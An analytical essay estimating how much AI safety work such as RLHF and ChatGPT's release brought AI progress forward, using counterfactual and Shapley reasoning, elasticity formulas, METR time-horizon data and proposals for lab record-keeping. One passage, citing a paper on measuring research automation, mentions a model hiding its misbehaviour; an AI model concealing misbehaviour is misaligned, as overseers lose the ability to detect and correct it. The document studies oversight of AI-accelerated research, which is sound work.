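Habryka and Christiano were thinking of different totals. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. About $100 billion of it went to new companies and the rest to organisations like Google and Microsoft. An increase of $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of that size.

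Habryka also checked whether one product could plausibly matter so much. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% depending on the year, and that about half of that variation depends on how well products do. This puts the effect of all products at $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of it for his estimate to hold. He thought this was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years. After analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

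Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and each $300,000 salary came with $600,000 of equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI. Their entire workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000 people. This participant guessed that the large companies would invest about $50 billion in total.

If the total were $50 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a 20% increase. But Habryka's percentages would still give 2% to 5%, which is 8% to 20% of a quarter (half of a half). So the size of the total matters only to someone who trusts the $10 billion figure more than the percentages.

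### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AI of human-level generality forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He said the answer depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of the growth would have happened anyway, and how quickly returns diminish. He gave no calculation, but one can get close to his figure by treating the extra money as a head start. If investment grows by a factor g each year, raising it by a fraction x puts the industry where it would otherwise have been after

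T = log(1 + x) / log g years.

| Growth in investment | Head start from 2% more | Head start from 5% more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 18 days | 44 days |
| 2 times a year | 10 days | 26 days |
| 3 times a year | 7 days | 16 days |

An estimate of one to two weeks is consistent with investment that triples every year, or with slower growth if diminishing returns cancel part of the head start. Total AI investment, on Habryka's broad definition, probably grew more slowly than spending on the largest models, so the choice of growth rate alone can change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

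Overall, Christiano estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka made two adjustments and got 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AI of human-level generality. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

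The multiplier of three to five is a strong assumption. Habryka had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to bring advanced AI forward as a dollar spent on direct research. If a tenth of all AI investment goes to direct research, the average dollar does as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 research dollars. For the ChatGPT money to do three times as much as average, about half of it must go to direct research, and for five times, nearly all of it must. Companies hurrying to match a popular chatbot will spend much of the money on the product itself, so the upper end looks too high.

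Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The other five or six weeks in Habryka's estimate must come mainly from the race. A 10% chance that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by a year would be enough, because it adds five weeks to the average. Nobody can test a guess like that, because it concerns one event and the estimate depends on a possibility that Habryka himself thought unlikely.

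### Comparing like with like

| Source | What the figure covers | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | About 4 |
| Christiano | 2% to 5% more investment in AI | 7 to 14 |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 7 to 28 |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | 56 to 112 |
| Habryka, halved | The part of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | 28 to 56 |

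Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which gives the figure in the last row. After the adjustment, that figure is still 6 to 13 times Christiano's estimate for his own work.

Most of that gap comes from their disagreement about ChatGPT. The middle of Habryka's range for the release is five or six times the middle of Christiano's. Halving Christiano's range in the same way gives RLHF 3.5 to 14 days, which is not far from the few days he attributed to his own work. Christiano would not accept the halving, since he thought a chatbot without RLHF would have had a similar reception. And his footnote covers only his own work, while the last row covers everyone who worked on RLHF.

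Other people have given ratios instead of days, but these are easy to convert. The headcount argument's ceiling of 10% is 37 days a year. If safety papers help capabilities a tenth as much as capability research does, the figure drops to 1%, or about 4 days. With Steiner's ratio of 1,000 to 1, the effect is at most about 9 hours a year.

Estimates that include the founding of labs are much larger. If only 5% of the last decade's capability progress depended on labs that safety-minded people founded, and nobody else would have made that progress, the speedup is six months.

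### Sharing out the credit

Some of the dispute was about how to divide credit among causes. Christiano argued that if other influences on AI investment were each as important as Habryka judged ChatGPT to be, they would add up to vastly more than 100% of the variation. His examples included the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of Transformers.

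Another participant pointed out that variances add up in this way, but effects do not. Suppose AI investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion (the standard deviation), so its variance is 100² = 10,000. An independent cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion up or down has a variance of 10² = 100, or 1% of the total. It would take 100 such causes to account for all the variance, although their effects would sum to $1,000 billion if they all pushed the same way.

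Habryka acknowledged a slight error in his calculation. If his 50% corresponds to a standard deviation of $100 billion to $250 billion, and products account for half the variance, then a $10 billion effect would explain only 0.3% to 2% of the variance due to products. He had thought it needed to explain 8% to 20%, so the correction makes his $10 billion figure easier to believe.

Variance is a poor guide to N because it measures how much a cause might have differed, whereas N depends on what would have happened without that cause. ChatGPT needed fast chips as much as it needed any training method, but nobody in 2022 doubted that fast chips would exist, so they explain none of the variation between possible versions of 2023. Similarly, if RLHF was certain to arrive on the same day whoever worked on it, it explains no variance, however useful it was.

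Counterfactual credit, which N measures, can also add up to more than the total when a discovery needs two people. One participant gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company alone. Each gets credit for the company's full value, so their credits sum to twice that value. The participant thought that investment in AI might work the same way. Google might not have spent more if OpenAI had never shown that RLHF worked, or if Google had had different leaders.

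The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit among contributors so that their shares add up to the total. If the contributors join one at a time, each one's share is the amount the result improves when they join, averaged over every possible order. When a company needs both of its co-founders, each gets half the credit, because each joins last, and so adds all the value, in half the orders.

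Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT brought AI progress forward by 12 weeks. Suppose also that it would have had no effect without a strong language model or without a free public release, and half the effect, 6 weeks, without RLHF.

| Contributor | Weeks lost if only this one is removed | Shapley value in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12 | 5 |
| Public release | 12 | 5 |
| RLHF | 6 | 2 |
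| Sum | 30 | 12 |

RLHF adds something only if it comes last, after the model and the release are in place. That happens in two of the six possible orders and adds six weeks each time, so RLHF's average contribution across all six orders is two weeks. In this example, it is true both that RLHF sped AI up by six weeks and that it deserves two weeks of the credit. The six-week figure is the one to use for estimating what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF. The two-week figure is useful for comparing contributors without double counting.

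Shapley values require more guesses than N does, because the outcome has to be judged for every combination of contributors. Three contributors have 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024. The shares also depend on how the contributors are listed. If the public release is split into two contributors, say OpenAI's decision and Microsoft's money, and both are necessary, RLHF's share falls from 2 weeks to 1.5 even though nothing about RLHF has changed.

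### An illustrative formula

The 2023 estimates concern one researcher and one product. For a whole year of work by all the safety teams, one can at least set out the quantities involved. The following formula is an illustration, and the inputs are invented apart from the staff share, which is a rounded guess:

days gained per year = 365 × e × s × f × m × (1 − q)

The elasticity e is the percentage by which AI progress speeds up when research labour grows by 1%. The safety teams' share of staff is s, f is the fraction of their work that capability researchers can reuse, m is how much a reusable piece of safety work helps compared with ordinary capability work, and q is the fraction that someone else would have done anyway.

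| Input | Low case | High case | High case ÷ low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of progress to research labour (e) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Safety share of staff (s) | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Reusable fraction (f) | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Influence multiplier (m) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Part that nobody else would have done (1 − q) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Days gained per year | 0.46 | 32 | 70 |

In the low case, a tenth of the work done by 5% of the staff is like having 0.5% more researchers. Half of that work would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.25%. Each 1% of extra labour adds 0.5% to progress, so the year's progress is 0.125% faster, a gain of about 11 hours. In the high case, the same 5% of staff help as much as 12.5% more researchers would, and the gain is a month.

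Neither case is extreme, yet their results differ by a factor of 70. The reusable fraction and the influence multiplier together account for a factor of 25. Even if economists measured the elasticity perfectly, the results would still differ by a factor of 50. The staff share, which outsiders have tried hardest to count, is also uncertain. The published estimate was 3.4%, and the labs called it too low. But changing the staff share would scale both results equally, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

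The right value of q probably changes over time. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum post replying to Christiano, argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition. Before ChatGPT, few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge and commercial pressure was low, so easy gains could go unclaimed. By the same reasoning, q should be higher now that several rich companies are searching for anything that improves a model.

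Christiano's guess about his own effect comes to 1.1 days a year, more than twice the low case's figure for all safety teams combined. So if he was right, the low case is too low for 2017 to 2020. The high case's figure for one year is about half of Habryka's estimate of RLHF's total effect.

Both could be right about different years, if rare successes account for most of the effect. If nine years out of ten looked like the low case and one looked like the high case, the average would be 3.6 days a year, even though no single year had an effect of that size.

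The formula also covers only ideas that pass from safety teams to capability teams, so it leaves out the labs that safety-minded people founded and the delays that safety teams cause. If rivals had also stopped and nobody had made up the time, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 would have outweighed the low case many times over and cancelled about a third of the high case.

### How much does extra research labour speed up AI?

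The elasticity is the only input that economists have studied much. They mainly want to know whether AI systems that do research could set off an explosion in AI progress, but the elasticity also determines how much a safety researcher's reusable ideas are worth.

*AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides, presents two views without favouring either. In one, cognitive labour drives half of progress, so ten times as much labour makes progress about five times as fast. In the other, no amount of labour could more than double the speed, because experiments and other bottlenecks limit it.

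Safety teams contribute little compared with all research labour, so it hardly matters for them whether the part of progress that doesn't scale with labour is treated as a fixed bottleneck. If labour grows by 5% and half of progress scales directly with it, progress speeds up by 2.5%. If the other half is a fixed bottleneck, it speeds up by 2.4%. The two estimates differ much only when labour grows several times over. For a small change, the result depends mainly on whether half is the right share to assume.

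Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research institute Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly research insight and experiments depend on each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to produce one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 observations of staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the labs responded by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

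The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a firm raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. Above 1, the two replace each other easily, while near 0, researchers are of little use without computing power. The same data gave an estimate of 2.58 in a model that counts raw computing power and −0.10 in a model that counts how many experiments a lab can run at the size of its largest models. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the model, then, labs appear able to replace computing power with researchers either easily or not at all.

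The data were rough. The staff figures did not separate researchers from other employees, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over the years. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of computing power in a different way, their first estimate fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89.

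Both numbers are elasticities of substitution, which describe how e in the formula would change if labour grew much faster than computing power. This is crucial for predicting what happens when AI systems do the research, but it doesn't directly give the value of e today.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much research effort increases when a lab adds researchers. If a lab could get more research done by moving a dollar from chips to salaries, it would keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each produced the same amount of research. At that point, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 1% more researchers would give about 0.33% more research effort.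 Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, which would make the salary share 41%.

To get from research effort to AI progress takes two more steps. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms and the effort that goes into them have both roughly tripled each year, so that in the long run 1% more effort gives about 1% more efficiency. The effect within a single year may be smaller. The slides attribute about half of recent progress to better software and the rest to more computing power. Putting these together gives

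e ≈ 0.33 × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17.

With that value, the low case falls from 0.46 to 0.16 days a year and the high case from 32 to 8. Under the headcount argument, 10% more researchers meant up to 10% more progress, which implies an e of 1, about six times the value used here.

The 0.17 estimate is questionable, partly because it combines figures from different sources and years. When a lab can't buy as many chips as it wants, its spending shares reflect what was available as well as what works best. New staff often arrive together with more chips, which makes the value of hiring them look higher than 0.17. But an idea from a safety team comes without chips, so the capability team has to use its own to test it.

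The shares are also changing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI agents do more of the research, headcount becomes a worse measure of each team's labour. A small safety team that runs thousands of agents might produce more reusable work than a larger team did in 2023. Labs don't publish what they spend on these agents, for safety teams or any others.

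Their growth figures also mean that one can't simply add up yearly gains from the formula, because each year's extra ideas make new ones harder to find. Suppose research effort triples every year and safety teams' ideas permanently add about 9% to it, as in the high case. The lab's lead over where it would otherwise have been then builds up to 28 days, since log 1.0875 / log 3 is 0.076 of a year, and stays there however long the safety teams keep working. Adding up 32 days a year for ten years would give almost 11 months, which is far too much.

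Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to run experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. An expected 40% more progress from twice the researchers would imply an elasticity of log 1.4 / log 2, or 0.49. Managers of capability teams could also say which of their methods came from safety teams and how long they would have taken to find them. Their answers would be guesses too, but they would help estimate the reusable fraction and the influence multiplier, neither of which has been estimated.

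## Could measurements of AI progress reveal the effect?

All the estimates in days depend on somebody's judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Measurements of AI progress might avoid this problem. If safety teams affect the pace of AI, a good enough record could show the pace changing when a team forms, disbands or halts a training run, but only if the change is larger than the measurement error.

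### Two measures of pace

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

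p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the post presenting the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

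The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models topped the index by November. When Hong tried them on Epoch's everyday tasks, neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a high score does not guarantee useful work.

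### How large would the effect have to be?

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Christiano's guess about his own work was a speed-up of a few tenths of a percent. A speed-up of 0.3% changes the doubling time to

131 / 1.003 ≈ 130.6 days,

which is a change of less than half a day in a quantity whose interval is 54 days wide.

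Suppose METR measured the pace of AI progress in two periods, one with safety teams and one without, as precisely as it has measured the pace since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a standard error of about ln(161 / 107) / 3.92, or 10%, for each estimate. The difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 15%, and the difference would need to be roughly twice that to stand out from noise. The two periods would therefore have to differ in pace by about a third, more than a hundred times the 0.3%.

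Some of the error in the interval comes from the choice of tasks, and that part would largely cancel if METR used the same tasks for both periods. Changing the tasks can move the estimate considerably. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for a rough estimate of how fast AI is improving, but 10% is 13 days, over 30 times the change we are looking for.

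A rate is also the wrong thing to look for if a safety team's influence happened once. A method that arrives N days early moves the whole curve N days to the left and leaves its slope unchanged. If the horizon doubles every T days, it is then higher than it would have been by a factor of

2^(N / T).

The table applies this to some of the estimates above, using 131 days for T and a pace of 14 points a year for Epoch's index.

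| Shift | Where the figure comes from | Horizon multiplied by | Points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 days | Christiano's own work | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| 42 days | Anthropic's November delay, if none of it is made up | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 112 days | Upper end of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 183 days | Founding of labs, if 5% of a decade's progress depended on it | 2.6 | 7.0 |

In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that the error in a single model's horizon is about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. It said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. By that standard, only the effect in the last row is clearly visible in one model's score. A trend fitted to many models is more precise, but detecting a shift in it requires knowing what the trend would otherwise have been.

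In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through the easier range between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2025, which is also when the investment that followed ChatGPT would have begun to affect them. Some of the fast progress that people attribute to that investment could therefore be due to how similar the tasks in this range are in difficulty.

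The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for growth in the index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17% difference could come from OpenAI's version of the index, the different starting dates or a real change of pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening.

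### What an outsider with inside data could find

Anthropic monitors its own research for a much larger effect. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the company's threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. That is a 100% speed-up, over 300 times Christiano's 0.3%, and it has still been hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached it.

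In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the twofold threshold.

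METR then spent 11 weeks with internal data that few outsiders had ever seen. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even in this estimate, the best-informed one made public, a year at the new pace could equal anywhere from 475 to 1,095 days at the old one.

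METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, the remaining fifth is 20 percentage points, which includes the effects of new data, hiring, research breakthroughs and anything else. A contribution of 0.3 points from safety staff could easily go unnoticed among these. Some of the safety staff's contribution might even be part of the 80%, since alignment training helps make a model a useful research assistant.

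Measuring progress over a longer period would reduce the influence of luck. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposes that labs check for three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, because a shorter spurt might be a fluke. But other influences on progress are also more likely to change over a longer period. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for instance because of reinforcement learning, with no increase in research effort.

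### Teams that ended, runs that stopped

Economists faced with a problem like this look for a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. They compare what happened to those affected with what happened to similar people or firms:

effect = (change at the affected lab) − (change at other labs).

The subtraction removes whatever influenced every lab, such as better chips.

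OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and disbanded it in May 2024, within days of both men resigning. METR's doubling time is 131 days if the fit starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024, but that difference does not by itself show that progress sped up once the team was gone.

Many other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same week and its first reasoning model, o1, four months later. METR's faster trend starts before the team ended and includes other companies' models. Leike went to Anthropic, one of the few labs similar enough to serve as a comparison, so the same event may have slowed OpenAI and helped Anthropic. OpenAI moved other members of the team to different research groups, so the comparison gives little evidence about a lab with no safety research.

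The 2026 pauses have clearer dates, but they too came with other changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training after the summer's incidents, so neither can show how the other would have progressed without a pause. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Over nearly the same months, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. If OpenAI's models improve quickly next year, the timing won't show whether the additional safety work or the more capable agents caused it.

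One could instead compare labs with large safety teams and labs with small ones. A small team may mean that a company is young, short of chips or run by people with different priorities, and each of those affects its pace. Causation can also run the other way, because a lab that is doing well can afford more safety staff.

This comparison also misses the effect of shared ideas. Suppose one lab's safety team publishes a method that brings every lab's next model forward by 10 days. The gap between the labs doesn't change, although N is +10. Subtracting other labs' progress removes the spread of ideas that worries critics of safety teams, and leaves only effects that stay inside one company, such as its own delays and its unpublished methods.

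### The deaths of leading scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The effect of a sudden death is easier to isolate than that of a team closure, because a company closes a team for reasons that may also affect its research, whereas a sudden death has nothing to do with how a field is going. They compared the dead scientists' co-authors with co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, weighted by quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

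*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how whole fields changed after the deaths of 452 leading scientists. Former collaborators published less in the dead scientist's field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive.

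Together, the two studies show that the measured effect depends on whom one counts. Looking only at close colleagues would have shown a loss and missed the newcomers. A leading safety researcher's departure from AI might likewise slow her team but draw in others with different ideas, so her colleagues could publish less while the field advanced faster.

The method needs many cases because each one is noisy. A colleague's output can rise or fall for a hundred reasons, and only the average over many deaths brings out the common part. If the thing being measured varies by σ from case to case for unrelated reasons, an effect of size δ needs roughly

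n = (2σ / δ)²

independent cases to stand out. Suppose a lab's pace varies by 20%. An effect of 5% then needs 64 cases, and an effect of 0.3% needs nearly 18,000. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier labs, and their best-known departures were resignations by people who had reasons to leave. Researchers could still apply the design to safety researchers' co-authors and count papers. That would measure influence on published work, which is some distance from the date on which a capability arrives.

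### Asking experts more carefully

If events cannot settle the question, a well-run survey can still make people's guesses comparable. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey with eight people experienced in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The pilot was about whether automated research would triple the pace of AI progress, but researchers could use the same design to study the effect of safety teams.

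The organisers defined pace as growth in effective compute, which is how much more computing power a developer would need to match a newer model using only the older model's algorithms. If a model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. The organisers then asked for the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the two groups gave 20.5% and 18%, so this development accounted for most of their disagreement.

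Asking the same questions about safety teams could show where Christiano and Habryka disagree. One could ask people how many days RLHF brought AI forward, then ask again supposing that a lab with no ties to OpenAI's safety researchers had been building its own version in 2022. The dispute would be mainly about replaceability if the answers converged, and about how much chatbots matter if they didn't.

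Effective compute would also be a useful unit for measuring single methods, though the result depends on what counts as equal performance. Judged by contractors' preferences, RLHF improved GPT-3 more than a hundredfold increase in size did, but the small RLHF model they preferred lacked the large model's knowledge. METR's pilot left the judgement of equal performance to an imagined panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.

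The pilot was small, some participants seem to have understood the questions differently, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters also learn from being right or wrong, but nobody will ever find out what date D(without) was. Staff would not obviously give better estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the whole company's gain was about twofold. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

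### When agents do much of the research

OpenAI's figures show that agents are quickly making headcount a poor measure of research labour. According to the Russian report, the work agents do has grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows where safety staff fall in that range. Suppose they are 5% of researchers. If each of them spends $23,000 a day and everyone else spends $2,400, safety staff account for 34% of the agents' work. If the figures are reversed, they account for about 0.5%. The safety share mattered little to the spread of results in the earlier illustrative formula, but it could now be off by a factor of 60.

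A dollar spent on agents also buys more in some kinds of work than in others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because its results are harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers, if agents doubled each capability researcher's output but raised each safety researcher's by only half, a safety team with 5% of the staff would drop from 5% of the lab's research output to 3.8% without anyone changing jobs.

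Chan and colleagues want companies to find out whether automation favours capabilities over safety. Companies would test AI systems on safety and capability tasks separately, survey staff about how much AI helps them in each kind of work and, at greater expense, run randomised trials that compare people with and without AI. They would also track researchers' time, headcount, the division of computing power and the share of research spending that goes to computing power and other capital. These measures would not show how much a safety team's ideas help the capability teams, which would need different records.

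### The records that would help

Companies would have to keep, and let somebody else examine, at least these:

| Record | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Dates on which each capability first appeared inside the lab, including in unreleased models | The actual arrival date, D(with) |
| Planned dates for training runs and releases, written down in advance | How long delays really were, and how much of them the lab made up |
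| Every hold on a run or release, with who ordered it and why | The delays that safety staff caused |
| Staff time, agent spending and computing power, split between safety and capability work | The size of the safety effort |
| The origin of each method used to train a new model, with capability managers' estimates of when they would have found it | Reuse and replaceability |
| Capability scores for the same model with and without each safety method | Capability externalities |
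| Moves of staff between safety and capability teams | The effect of careers |

The fifth record would be the most valuable and the most awkward to keep. Managers would still be guessing, but their guesses would be better in the month a method arrives than three years later, after it has become famous. If labs were willing to hold back useful results, they could improve on these guesses with a small experiment, sharing some safety results with capability teams at once and others, chosen at random, after 60 days.

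Companies have reasons to keep this information private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hand other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument applies especially to the origin of training methods, because a list of the safety ideas that had improved Anthropic's models would be valuable to rivals. OpenAI says that labs should have to report signs that AI is accelerating its own development, but those signs do not include where ideas came from.

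Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments or auditors, which might then publish totals for the whole industry. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic has already shared data with METR that included headcount and "attribution of progress to specific staff". METR used the data to study how much AI speeds up research. An auditor could use the same kind of record to work out how much of a lab's progress its managers credit to safety team members.
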